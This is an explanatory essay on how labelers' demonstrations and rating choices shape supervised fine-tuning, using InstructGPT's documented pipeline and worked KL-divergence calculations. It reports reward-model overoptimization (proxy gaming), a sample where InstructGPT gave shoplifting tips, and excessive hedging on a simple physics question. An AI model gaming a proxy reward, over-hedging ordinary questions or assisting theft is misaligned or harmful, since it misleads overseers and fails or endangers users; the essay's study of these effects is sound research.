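# How human demonstrations and rater choices shape supervised fine-tuning

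## What supervised fine-tuning takes from people

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training that raises the probability a language model gives to a fixed set of example answers. It usually follows pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge amount of text. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model. Given a question, a base model may answer it or may continue with more questions, because pages of questions are common on the web. Developers use SFT to make the model usually answer, and the result is called the SFT model.

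Each training example pairs a prompt with a demonstration, the answer the model is trained to imitate. Labelers, who write or judge answers for a developer, may write demonstrations from scratch or edit and approve a model's drafts. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed application papers from 2023 to 2025 and found a continuing shift towards data generated by open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A labeler's contribution to a demonstration can therefore be as small as approving or rejecting a draft.

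The quantity that training lowers is the SFT loss, the average negative log-probability of the demonstrations:

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is a prompt, $y_i$ is its demonstration, and $\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability that the model with parameters $\theta$ gives to the whole demonstration. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. A token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and the same token at 0.9 adds 0.11. The formula does not depend on whether the answer is true. Jiang and colleagues place SFT close to behaviour cloning, an older technique from reinforcement learning research in which a learner copies an expert's actions without any explicit reward, and which depends heavily on the quality of the expert.

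Many developers then have labelers rate answers. Each rater sees several answers to the same prompt and marks which ones are better. A reward model learns from these comparisons to score answers. The difference between two answers' scores represents the log odds that a rater would prefer the higher-scoring one, so a difference of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in its favor.

Preference optimization is training after SFT that uses such comparisons to change the model's answers. In the best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used this sequence to build OpenAI's InstructGPT. The method of *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) drops the separate reward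 model and trains on the comparisons themselves with a simple classification loss. In both cases the underlying objective has the same two parts:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first part is the average reward. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is usually the SFT model. In reinforcement learning, a "policy" is a model that chooses outputs. The coefficient $\beta$ scales the penalty.

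KL divergence, the distance in that charge, measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Suppose that every answer to some prompt is either confident or hedged. The base model produces each half of the time, and the SFT model is confident 90% of the time. The divergence of the SFT model from the base model is then

$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} = 0.529 - 0.161 = 0.368 \text{ nats}$$

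or 0.53 bits. (Natural logarithms give nats, base-2 logarithms give bits.) Two identical distributions have a divergence of zero. Swap the two models in the formula and the result is 0.511 nats, so KL divergence isn't a distance in the ordinary sense, and it matters whose answers the average runs over. The penalty above averages over the answers of the model in training, which people call the reverse direction. SFT goes the other way: Lambert, in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, a set of lecture slides, derives that minimizing the SFT loss is exactly minimizing the forward KL divergence, the one that averages over the demonstrations.

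### A stand-in for quality

A developer wants answers that are correct and useful, whether or not a rater notices. Nobody can write that goal into a loss function, so supervised fine-tuning uses answers that labelers wrote or approved as a proxy.

A rater might compare two answers to the prompt "A shirt costs £80 after a 20% discount. What did it cost before?" One is "£100, I think, because 80 is four fifths of 100." The other gives a method (add the percentage back to undo the discount), a worked step (20% of £80 is £16, so the shirt cost £96) and a tip that the same method works for any sale price. The second answer is wrong, but a rater with forty more items to get through could easily pick it.

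Goodhart's law covers what happens when someone pushes on such a proxy. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, quote it as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." They also measured it, in preference optimization. Since human labels are expensive, they let a large "gold" reward model play the part of the humans, trained smaller proxy reward models on its verdicts, and optimized a language model against those proxies. The gold score rose at first and later fell. For reinforcement learning they fitted it as

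$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta' \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}})}$$

where $\pi_{\text{init}}$ is the model before preference optimization and $\alpha$ and $\beta'$ are fitted constants. They point out that a proxy which equals the target plus independent, well-behaved noise could not produce the fall. With noise alone, the gold score would keep rising, only more slowly than the proxy promised. So the proxies must have been wrong in some more structured way. All of this concerns training that comes after SFT, against a machine judge, and it can't by itself tell anyone how an SFT model behaves.

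### The claim in four premises

The claim under examination is that an SFT model is already optimized towards what labelers judge good, before any reward model exists. It needs four premises:

1. Labelers' judgment differs systematically from the target quality.
2. That judgment decides what enters the training data.
3. Likelihood training reproduces what labelers let in, including features nobody asked for.
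4. A KL penalty that takes the SFT model as its reference counts none of this movement.

Premise 1 depends on the word "systematically". Labelers' unrelated mistakes mostly average out over thousands of examples, but a taste they share does not. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) provides decent evidence of a shared taste for assertiveness. The researchers generated answers of varying assertiveness and complexity and had annotators judge them. The annotators preferred the more assertive answers, assertiveness distorted their marking of errors, and their overall preference scores gave too little weight to factuality and inconsistency. The researchers also report evidence, which they call preliminary, that later training with RLHF may increase assertiveness disproportionately. Neither finding covers people who write answers, and they might not show the same taste as people who compare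 finished ones.

Somebody has to decide what goes into the demonstrations, so the substantive claim in premise 2 is that those decisions leave a pattern strong enough to matter. The method in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2025) depends on such a pattern. It treats demonstrations as carriers of implicit human preferences and looks for a reward model whose optimal policy, under a KL penalty, matches the demonstrations. If demonstrations were a neutral record of correct answers, the recovered reward model would favor correctness. But fitting to any consistent body of text will produce some reward model, so a successful fit can't separate the labelers' taste from the quality they were aiming at.

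The mechanism for premise 3 follows from the loss. If a labeler approves the £96 answer, training raises the probability of the wrong figure, the worked layout and the closing tip alike, though the labeler may have cared only about the layout. An experiment by Chu and colleagues, described in Lambert's slides, shows how literal this copying can be. They trained models on a visual navigation task that gave directions as north or east, then tested them on left and right. Accuracy on the changed version started at 80.8%. Reinforcement learning raised it to 91.8%, whereas SFT lowered it to 1.3%. The training examples all used compass directions, but nobody wanted a model limited to them. Those directions were a convention of the task, not a human preference, so the result supports the mechanism but doesn't show how strongly it acts on something as diffuse as tone.

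Premise 4 is mostly arithmetic. If preference optimization moves the earlier SFT model from being confident 90% of the time to 95%, the new model's divergence is 0.017 nats from the SFT model and 0.495 nats from the base model. The penalty measures only the divergence from the SFT model, so it leaves out most of the distance from the base model.

There is a further consequence, which follows from the exact solution of the penalized objective:

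$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities sum to one. The best policy is the reference policy with each answer's probability multiplied by a factor that depends on its reward. If the reward model is indifferent between confident and hedged answers, the SFT model's odds of 9 to 1 pass straight through to the final model. To get back to even odds, the reward model would have to score hedged answers higher by $\beta \ln 9$, about $2.2\beta$. A reward model that learned from raters with the labelers' own taste for confidence would push the other way.

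The usual measurements also leave out the changes made by SFT. Ouyang and colleagues calculated their KL penalty relative to the SFT model, and Gao and colleagues measured distance from a model already trained for two passes over InstructGPT's human demonstrations. Gao and colleagues also shifted the reward scale so that this starting model scored zero. Their curves therefore start at zero distance and zero reward for a model that SFT had already changed.

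Premise 4 applies to a shrinking share of training recipes, though. Lambert notes that the 2026 recipes for GLM-5 and for Kimi K2 to K3, large models from Chinese developers, use no KL penalty to a reference model, and that many recipes for training on automatically checkable tasks had already dropped it. One run in the slides applies reinforcement learning directly to a base model, with no SFT stage, so there is no SFT movement to miss. When developers do SFT and then train without a penalty, the SFT movement also goes uncounted, but not because of the penalty. A penalty with a better reference would still not fix a faulty proxy. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes KL control as a "last-resort hedge" that limits how far the policy may move but does not correct the proxy. Gao and colleagues found something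 similar in their setup, where the penalty affected the gold score much as stopping the training early did, though they warn that this result could be sensitive to their settings.

### The case that imitation is harmless

One objection to the claim is that "optimized" is the wrong word, because imitation copies people and doesn't maximize anything. The SFT loss reaches its minimum when the model's answers have the same distribution as the demonstrations, and slicker or more flattering answers can't lower it further. A reward model's score has no such limit, because some stranger answer may always score higher, and this open-ended search is what makes Gao and colleagues' curve turn down. If labelers get one sum in fifty wrong, a perfect imitator will make errors at the same rate, but the loss won't favor tricks that no labeler would have used.

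In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) examine six published arguments that a sufficiently advanced learner trained to imitate humans would pose an extinction risk, and explain why they think each goes wrong. Their conclusion is about catastrophe, and a model that is safe in that sense can still be overconfident about everyday questions. But the underlying idea, that the worst an imitator does is roughly the worst the people it imitates do, also applies to these smaller failures.

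The SFT objective also seems to help. Forward KL divergence heavily penalizes a model for giving almost no probability to something the demonstrations contain, so the model has to cover the minority of hedged answers as well as the confident majority. Reverse KL would allow it to concentrate on one kind of answer. Jiang and colleagues cite a model that learned from only 1,000 carefully chosen pairs and performed comparably to much larger models. A set that small can hardly teach a model much that is new. On this view, SFT selects among the ways of responding that the base model already has. This is a mild intervention, but a necessary one because preference optimization needs a starting point.

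Seen this way, premise 4 describes a sensible design if the developer trusts the labelers' conduct, because the SFT model is then the right thing to stay close to. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) starts from that ideal, a penalty for departing from a trusted demonstrator. It then shows that a penalty for departing from a learned imitator of the demonstrator can constrain less, which is a weakness that defenders of SFT have to accept. An ordinary imitator rules out an action only if its training data establish that the demonstrator would never take it.

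The claim that SFT is "mild" is probably the weakest part of this case. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with both SFT and reinforcement learning, over dozens of settings. At equal performance on the new task, the SFT versions had lost more of their older abilities, and the amount of forgetting tracked the KL divergence from the starting model. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that SFT forgot more than reinforcement learning, contrary to the intuition that training a model to cover the full range of outputs should preserve its existing abilities.

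Shenfeld and colleagues built a toy task in which a network sees a digit and may name any digit of the same parity, so many different ways of answering are correct. SFT moved the network toward whichever labels were arbitrarily chosen, however far they were from its existing behavior. When the labels were as close as possible to what the network already did, it forgot even less with SFT than with reinforcement learning. How far SFT moves a model therefore depends on which of the acceptable answers someone chose to put in the data. These experiments measured forgetting and did not test the influence of people's tastes. The language model they used had also already been instruction-tuned, so the size of the effect on a raw base model is uncertain.

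The claim that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) maximizes nothing is harder to refute. Jiang and colleagues respond by showing algebraically that SFT is a special case of reinforcement learning with a hidden reward. The reward is zero for every answer except the demonstrated one, whose reward is the inverse of the probability the model currently gives it, so the least expected demonstrations affect the model most. The algebra is correct, but it redescribes the same gradient and doesn't turn a model that imitates into one that searches for high scores.

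What a model learns from supervised fine-tuning (SFT) depends partly on how the data was selected before training. If ten labelers each write an answer and all ten go into the data, the model learns to imitate all ten people. If a rater keeps only the best of the ten, the model learns to imitate the answers the rater prefers, and its typical answer will resemble what a typical labeler writes only on a good day, in the rater's judgment. In that case the rater has already searched for high-scoring answers, and the strength of that search can be calculated from the share of answers kept. Unfiltered and selected datasets could therefore deserve quite different verdicts, even though training on either is called SFT.

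## Listing every human choice in one documented pipeline: InstructGPT

Outsiders can't judge how heavily people selected a set of demonstrations without a record of who chose what, and few developers publish one. The best public record is still the one for InstructGPT, the models that OpenAI built from its base model GPT-3. In January 2022, OpenAI made them the default on its API, the service through which customers' software calls its models. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers set values and gather data for their models, summarizes how OpenAI hired InstructGPT's labelers and notes that no further information exists for GPT-4 and follow-up work.

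InstructGPT is dated, and many developers have replaced hand-written answers with model drafts. But someone still has to choose the labelers, instructions and prompts, and decide which trained model to keep. InstructGPT's documentation shows who made those choices and why.

### Recruitment

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labeling company. They screened the candidates in four ways:

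- Candidates flagged sensitive text, and the researchers measured how often the flags matched their own.
- Candidates ranked several model answers to the same prompt, and the researchers again measured agreement with their own labels.
- Candidates wrote answers to a few delicate prompts, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7.
- Candidates said for which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech. The researchers could not legally hire on demographic criteria, so they asked this instead.

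The soft cutoffs were 75% agreement on flags and rankings, and a score of 6 out of 7 for writing. The researchers then made the final choice subjectively.

The first three tests all reward a candidate for judging or writing as the researchers would. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) uses InstructGPT as an example of what it calls the extension model, in which labelers extend the designers' own judgment. That seems right, and Ouyang and colleagues say they are aligning the model to their own preferences as well as the labelers'. Labelers picked this way probably share some of the researchers' tastes, even ones the instructions don't mention. The InstructGPT paper doesn't give the number of candidates, so nobody outside OpenAI can calculate how strict the filter was.

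Who the labelers were is also less clear than later citations suggest. The researchers sent the team a voluntary, anonymous survey, and 19 people, roughly half the team, answered. Ten (52.6%) identified as Southeast Asian and six (31.6%) as white, though respondents could pick more than one ethnicity. The most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi (22% each) and American (17%). About three quarters of the respondents were under 35, and 17 had an undergraduate or master's degree. The gender split was nearly even.

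With so few replies, one person moves a percentage by about five points. *Decoding Alignment* reports the 53% as labelers based in Southeast Asia, although the question was about ethnicity. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes Filipino and Bangladeshi nationals as 50% of all OpenAI's crowd workers, but they were 44% of the people who replied. A young, well-educated and mostly non-American group might well differ from OpenAI's customers in idiom or ideas of politeness. Studies of labeler background test such differences directly, but this survey can't show whether any of them affected the model.

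### Instructions and the chat room

The researchers kept guiding the labelers after hiring them. They wrote the guidelines, revised them as the project went on, and answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) also lists direct feedback on specific examples and informal conversations. Ouyang and colleagues kept the team small partly to make this contact easy. All 19 survey respondents agreed that the instructions made their task clear.

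When researchers rule on an awkward prompt in a chat room, the whole team sees the ruling at once. This reduces random disagreement, but it also turns the researchers' opinion into a shared habit, which doesn't average out of the data. Someone auditing the dataset later could read the written guidelines and still miss these rulings.

The most consequential instruction told labelers how to prioritize helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. The researchers told them to put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, which they describe as "what we really care about." They explain that using the second order in training would have forced difficult decisions about when a model should refuse, which they left to future work. The published excerpts of the guidelines come from the final evaluations, so their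 order of priorities is the opposite of the one labelers were given for the demonstrations.

In one published sample, the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT was asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. It suggested targeting poorly monitored shelves, switching bar codes and bribing an employee. The researchers attributed this to the priority on helpfulness in their training data. The model had been through both SFT and reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from the sample which stage was responsible.

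The change of priorities makes the final evaluation a somewhat more independent test, since a model couldn't do well on it just by matching the training criterion. But the same team of contractors supplied the training data and did the main evaluations, so preferences that weren't in any instructions could affect both. The evaluation guidelines even encourage raters to use their own preferences in borderline cases, by asking themselves which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

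### Prompts

Labelers also wrote 11,295 of the 12,725 prompts (89%) in the SFT training split, and API users wrote the other 1,430. OpenAI relied on labelers because it needed instructions to train its first instruction-following model, and people rarely sent instructions to plain GPT-3. In the later stages, users wrote 80% of the reward model's training prompts and all of the prompts for reinforcement learning.

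The labelers wrote three kinds of prompt. Some were arbitrary tasks, which the researchers asked them to keep varied. Some were based on use cases from applications for API access. The rest paired one instruction with several example queries and responses. The researchers turned each set of $K$ pairs into $K$ training examples, each using a different pair as the question and answer and the other $K-1$ as context. One labeler's idea with five pairs became five training examples, so the labelers contributed fewer than 11,295 separate ideas.

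The user prompts came from people trying an earlier version of InstructGPT in OpenAI's web interface. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted API users from a waitlist that it had first seeded with its own employees, which skewed the group towards people in the company's networks. The researchers removed near-duplicates and personal information and capped each organization at roughly 200 prompts. Labelers then had to guess what the user wanted without seeing the context, and they skipped prompts whose task was very unclear, so the model had fewer chances to learn how to handle unclear requests.

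The source of the prompt also affected the length of the answers. The median demonstration was 18 tokens for a labeler's prompt and 39 for a user's. A set dominated by labelers' prompts therefore teaches the model to give short answers, whether or not anyone intended it. This may have affected the results of a test with toxic prompts, in which the SFT model's outputs were the least toxic of all the models' but also the ones raters liked least. The researchers suggest that the model may have been producing very short or degenerate responses.

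The researchers chose labelers for their handling of sensitive material, but labelers marked only 0.9% of the SFT training prompts as sensitive, compared with 6.9% of those for the reward model. The annotation fields changed during the project, so these shares don't cover every prompt. If this screening shaped InstructGPT, it probably did so more through comparisons than through demonstrations.

Ouyang and colleagues also came close to testing the dataset as a whole by fine-tuning GPT-3 separately on about a million examples each from FLAN and T0, two collections of academic language tasks rewritten as instructions. Raters preferred these models to the 175-billion-parameter SFT model only 29.8% and 26.8% of the time, although the SFT model had learned from only about 13,000 examples. The researchers point out that classification and question answering, which dominate academic datasets, made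 up only about 18% of what API customers asked for. This is decent evidence that the choice of data matters more than its quantity here. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the prompts, because the answers differed too, and the raters came from the team that had written the SFT model's demonstrations.

### Two different SFT models

The paper uses the name "SFT model" for two models that the researchers trained and chose differently. One is the baseline in the published comparisons, and the other is the starting point for reinforcement learning and the reference policy for the KL penalty.

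The researchers trained the baseline for 16 epochs, or passes through the demonstrations. Its validation loss, the SFT loss on demonstrations kept out of training, showed overfitting after the first epoch, but further epochs improved both the reward model's scores and human ratings. The researchers tried different learning rates and numbers of epochs and kept the models with the best reward-model scores on validation prompts, because they had found that these scores predicted human preference better than validation loss did.

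The two measures probably moved in different directions because validation loss depends on how much probability the model gives to a labeler's exact words. After many passes over the same answers, a model may give very little probability to other phrasings, which raises the loss even if the answers it generates have improved.

OpenAI used a reward model's scores to choose which SFT model to keep as the InstructGPT baseline. That reward model was trained on labelers' comparisons of answers, mostly from supervised models. This complicates the claim that an SFT model is optimized towards labelers' judgment before any reward model exists. The scores never entered the SFT training loss, but they determined which model was kept, so the baseline reflects some preference selection as well as what the demonstrations taught.

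The researchers also used reward-model scores to choose the prompt for the GPT-3 baseline and the checkpoints, or saved stages of training, for the FLAN and T0 baselines. For the GPT-3 prompt, two of the researchers held a competition in which each spent an hour looking for their best two prefixes, and the prefix with the highest score won.

Newer work supports part of OpenAI's reasoning. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chang, Zhang and Wu, 2026) compared rules for choosing a checkpoint on small mathematics and commonsense datasets. Over 60 mathematics runs, the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss was 0.70 percentage points less accurate on new problems than the final checkpoint. Choosing by the accuracy of generated answers did 0.71 points better than choosing by loss, but only 0.01 points better than keeping the last checkpoint (95% interval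 −0.33 to 0.35). Validation loss therefore looks like a poor guide, but it's unclear whether a more elaborate rule gains anything over keeping the last checkpoint. The accuracy rule also measured correctness, whereas a reward-model score includes whatever else raters liked.

Sixteen epochs would be a questionable choice today. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that after about two epochs, validation loss shows overfitting, the judged score on the trained task stops improving, and general instruction-following gets worse. The paper's 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.78 on an instruction-following benchmark before fine-tuning, so it already had an ability that fine-tuning could weaken. Plain GPT-3 had much less of this ability, which might explain why extra epochs improved the scores from OpenAI's raters.

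The researchers trained the starting model for reinforcement learning on the demonstrations for only two epochs, with 10% pretraining data mixed in. They tried three to five learning rates, depending on model size, and picked one with low losses on held-out demonstrations and held-out pretraining text, without using a reward model. Human ratings had some influence on the recipe, because the researchers also compared several starting models by how raters scored the results of reinforcement learning. Only the 10% mix stood out, though the results weren't very sensitive to the choice of starting model.

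Confusing the SFT baseline with the two-epoch model that reinforcement learning started from leads to wrong conclusions about what reinforcement learning undid. One of the paper's bias tests, Winogender, measures how evenly a model divides its probability between sentences that differ only in a gendered pronoun, with 1 meaning an even split. The largest GPT-3 scored 0.735, the SFT baseline 0.503 and the final InstructGPT 0.737. These scores don't show that SFT made the model much more certain and reinforcement learning then reversed this, because the two-epoch model may never have become so certain. The final stage also mixed in more pretraining text, which could have helped raise the score.

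### Agreement among labelers

Ouyang and colleagues report that the labelers who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time. They call this quite high, and in earlier summarization work the researchers themselves agreed 73 ± 4% of the time. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives a lower figure of 63% for Anthropic, though the tasks differed.

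A simple model helps to interpret the number. Suppose that each comparison has one answer that most labelers favor, and that each labeler independently picks it with probability $p$. Two labelers then agree with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

Setting this equal to 0.726 gives $p \approx 0.84$, so a single labeler would disagree with the majority on about one comparison in six. Most comparisons had only one labeler, for cost reasons, so the data doesn't show which labels differ from the majority view. The agreement rate also doesn't measure whether the majority prefers correct answers, because two raters who both fall for a confident wrong answer count as agreeing.

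In one test of whether InstructGPT had merely learned the quirks of its own labelers, the researchers split the labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the training labelers' preferences with 72.4 ± 0.4% accuracy and the held-out group's with 69.6 ± 0.9%. The small gap is good evidence against overfitting to individuals. It also suggests that the labelers have similar preferences, which the argument about SFT depends on. But all the labelers had passed the same screening and worked under the same guidelines, so the result doesn't show whether people in general share these preferences or OpenAI selected or taught them.

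For the second check, OpenAI hired another set of labelers who produced no training data and took no screening test. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the training labelers did. They agreed with one another 77.3 ± 1.3% of the time, slightly more often than the training labelers, so screening was evidently not needed for this level of agreement.

This second result weakens the worry that screening created the preference for InstructGPT, but it tests only a narrow kind of generalization, because the new labelers came from the same two vendors and did the same sort of paid work. The main comparison was also easy. Training labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT to the largest GPT-3 85% of the time, but almost any audience will prefer a model that follows instructions to one that often doesn't. A bias towards confident or long-winded answers could have contributed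 to that 85% without changing which model won. OpenAI says more work is needed on broader groups of users and on prompts where people disagree about the right behavior.

### Hedging, and GPT-3 as the reference

InstructGPT sometimes hedged too much. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that too many unpredictable factors were involved to say. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this happened partly because they told labelers to reward epistemic humility, which may have led labelers to favor hedged outputs and the reward model to learn that preference. They ran no experiment to confirm this. If they are right, written guidance can outweigh raters' default preferences, since other annotators have favored assertive answers. The hedging would then come from the reward model rather than the demonstrations.

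One result hints that demonstrations taught a different kind of caution. TruthfulQA is a set of questions that tempt models into repeating common falsehoods. With ordinary question-and-answer prompts, automatic scoring rated 28.4% of the largest GPT-3's answers as true and 25.1% as both true and informative. For the SFT baseline, the figures were 51.5% and 27.1%. Answers that were true but uninformative rose from about 3% to 24%, which accounts for almost all of the apparent gain in truthfulness. This evidence is tentative because the researchers acknowledge that the automatic scores overstated the gains of their reinforcement-learning models, and because a reward model had helped to choose this baseline.

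The paper also has one result suggesting that the choice of reference policy may not matter much. Reinforcement learning had lowered scores on several public benchmarks, including the reading tests SQuADv2 and DROP. The researchers tried to prevent this by raising the KL coefficient $\beta$. Even at 2.0, 100 times the default, the scores didn't fully recover, and the reward on validation prompts fell substantially. They report similar results when using GPT-3 as the reference instead of the model from which reinforcement learning started.

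On these benchmarks, it made little difference whether the penalty counted the distance that SFT had already moved the model. The test didn't measure confidence, length or tone, the traits that labelers' tastes would be expected to shift. Training also started from a fine-tuned model, whichever reference the penalty used.

The reference might also matter less than the formula makes it seem because the default coefficient is only 0.02. For the SFT model with 9 to 1 odds on confident answers, the reward gap that restores even odds is $0.02 \ln 9 \approx 0.044$, which corresponds to raters preferring hedged answers about 51% of the time. At the optimum, the reference's tendencies therefore survive mainly where the reward model scores the answers almost equally. Real training stops before the optimum, so more of them may survive. Human ratings influenced the coefficient as well. Raters gave poor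 scores to models trained with a coefficient of 0 or 2, and the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02.

OpenAI also trained other models on samples that raters had scored highly, which adds another filter, but the selection points in the InstructGPT pipeline itself were these:

| Selection point | Who chose, and by what criterion | What it could shift | Where it enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Researchers, by agreement with their own labels, writing scores and a final subjective choice | Tastes shared with the researchers | Demonstrations and comparisons |
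| Guidelines and chat room | Researchers, with helpfulness first for training data | Compliance with harmful requests, uniform handling of edge cases | Demonstrations and comparisons |
| Labeler-written prompts | Labelers, asked for varied tasks and API use cases | Range of tasks, shorter answers | Mostly demonstrations |
| User prompts | API users from a waitlist, then researchers' filters | Emphasis on early customers' needs | Mostly comparisons and reinforcement learning |
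| Skipped prompts | Labelers, when the task was very unclear | Handling of ambiguous requests | Demonstrations and comparisons |
| Written answers | Labelers, by their best guess at the user's intent | Content, length and tone | Demonstrations |
| SFT baseline | Researchers, by reward-model score | Closeness to raters' preferences | Published SFT results only |
| Starting model and KL reference | Researchers, by validation losses for the learning rate and human ratings for the data mix | Starting point and what the penalty counts | Reinforcement learning |
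| Comparisons | Usually one labeler each, told to reward humility | Hedging | Reward model |
| KL coefficient | Researchers, guided by human ratings | How far the reward model can move the final model | Reinforcement learning |

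## Calculating how much optimization a human filter applies

InstructGPT's documentation shows where people made selections, but rarely how strict those selections were. In one common kind of selection, a model drafts answers and a rater approves some of them. A developer can calculate the strength of this filter from the share approved, which limits how far the filter can move a model trained on the approved answers. When people write answers from scratch, there is no approval rate, so estimating their influence takes a different method.

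### From an acceptance rate to nats

Suppose a model drafts answers to a prompt $x$, giving each answer $y$ the probability $p(y \mid x)$, and a rater accepts that answer with probability $A(x,y)$. The acceptance rate $a$ is the average of $A$ over the drafts. Among the accepted answers, the probability of $y$ is

$$q(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)\,A(x,y)}{a}$$

The distribution $q$ is the drafting model's distribution conditioned on acceptance. An answer that the rater accepts at twice the average rate becomes twice as common. An SFT model with enough capacity, trained on enough accepted answers, will approximate $q$. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) gives the same result for graded rewards, where each answer's weight is its original probability times its reward. With only a few hundred accepted answers, the approximation is worse because the model also learns incidental features of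 those answers.

The strength of the filter is the divergence of $q$ from $p$:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\ln \frac{A}{a}\right] = -\ln a + \mathbb{E}_q[\ln A]$$

Under a yes-or-no rule, the rater always accepts some answers and never accepts the others. $A$ is then 1 for every accepted answer, so the last term is zero and the filter moves the distribution by exactly $-\ln a$. That is 0.69 nats at an acceptance rate of 50%, 3.0 at 5% and 4.6 at 1%.

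A noisy rater might accept an answer on Monday and reject it on Tuesday. $\ln A$ is then negative for some accepted answers, which makes the divergence smaller. If a rater accepts 5% of answers at random, the accepted answers have the same distribution as the drafts, and the divergence is zero. The acceptance rate therefore gives only an upper bound on the divergence. To estimate the actual divergence, a developer could have several raters judge the same drafts and see how much $A$ varies.

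These figures measure distance from the model that wrote the drafts. If a developer fine-tunes a small base model on drafts from someone else's large one, the small model also becomes more like the large one, and the acceptance rate doesn't measure that change.

An overall acceptance rate can also hide a change in the mix of prompts. Suppose a yes-or-no rule keeps 9.9% of the drafts for the easier half of the prompts and 0.1% for the harder half. The overall rate is 5% and the total is still 3.0 nats, but 0.64 of those come from the shift toward easier prompts. The easier half now supplies 99% of the surviving examples, so the model sees almost no examples of how to handle the harder prompts.

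### Picking the best of n

Instead of accepting or rejecting drafts one at a time, a rater may see $n$ of them and keep the best. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, analyze this procedure with a reward function as the judge. The usual formula for its strength has a short derivation. Let $u$ be the share of possible drafts that rank below a given one. For a random draft, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1, and the highest of $n$ independent draws has density $n u^{n-1}$. The divergence is therefore

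$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln\!\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

or 1.84 nats at $n = 16$. A fixed cutoff that kept one draft in sixteen would come to $\ln 16 = 2.77$ nats. Best-of-16 is gentler because it keeps a winner from every batch, including batches where all sixteen drafts are mediocre. It's about as strong as a cutoff that keeps 16% of the drafts.

Papers on preference optimization have often treated this formula as exact. Beirami and colleagues prove that it is an upper bound, and a close one only when the same answer is unlikely to turn up twice. Paragraph-long answers easily meet that condition, but one-word answers often don't. If no answer has a probability above $\delta$, the error is at most $2n(n-1)\delta$, which is $480\delta$ at $n = 16$. In the paper's counterexample, a model has only two possible outputs, equally likely, so the divergence can't exceed $\ln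 2$, or 0.69 nats, but the formula grows without limit as $n$ increases.

Human raters create a similar cap when they rank coarsely. If a rater considers half of all drafts "fine" and picks at random among those, the selection can't exceed 0.69 nats either, no matter how many drafts the rater reads. Inconsistent ranking lowers the figure further. Beirami and colleagues also show that the best of $n$ drafts beats a single fresh draft at most $n/(n+1)$ of the time, which is 94% for sixteen drafts. This win rate is measured with the same reward used to pick the best draft, so a high rate can't show that the answers got better in any other sense.

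### A filter that likes long answers

A small example shows how a mild filter can improve correctness and spread a bias at the same time. Half of a base model's answers are correct and, independently, 30% are long. Raters are more likely to accept correct answers, by 0.2, and more likely to accept long ones, by 0.3:

| Kind of answer | Share in base model | Chance of acceptance | Share after one round | Share after two rounds |
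|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 35% | 0.3 | 36% | 28% |
| Correct and long | 15% | 0.6 | 31% | 48% |
| Wrong and short | 35% | 0.1 | 12% | 3% |
| Wrong and long | 15% | 0.4 | 21% | 21% |

Each share after the first round is the base share multiplied by its chance of acceptance and divided by the overall acceptance rate of 29%. The second round applies the same chances to the new shares. This calculation assumes that the SFT model reproduces the accepted distribution perfectly.

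After one round, 67% of the answers are correct and 52% are long. After two rounds, 76% are correct and 69% are long. A developer who tracked only accuracy would miss that wrong long answers become more common, rising from 15% of all answers in the base model to 21% after one round. Over the same round, the share of mistakes that are long rises from 30% to 63%. Length also becomes a misleading sign of care, since 75% of the short answers are correct after that round, compared with 60% of the long ones.

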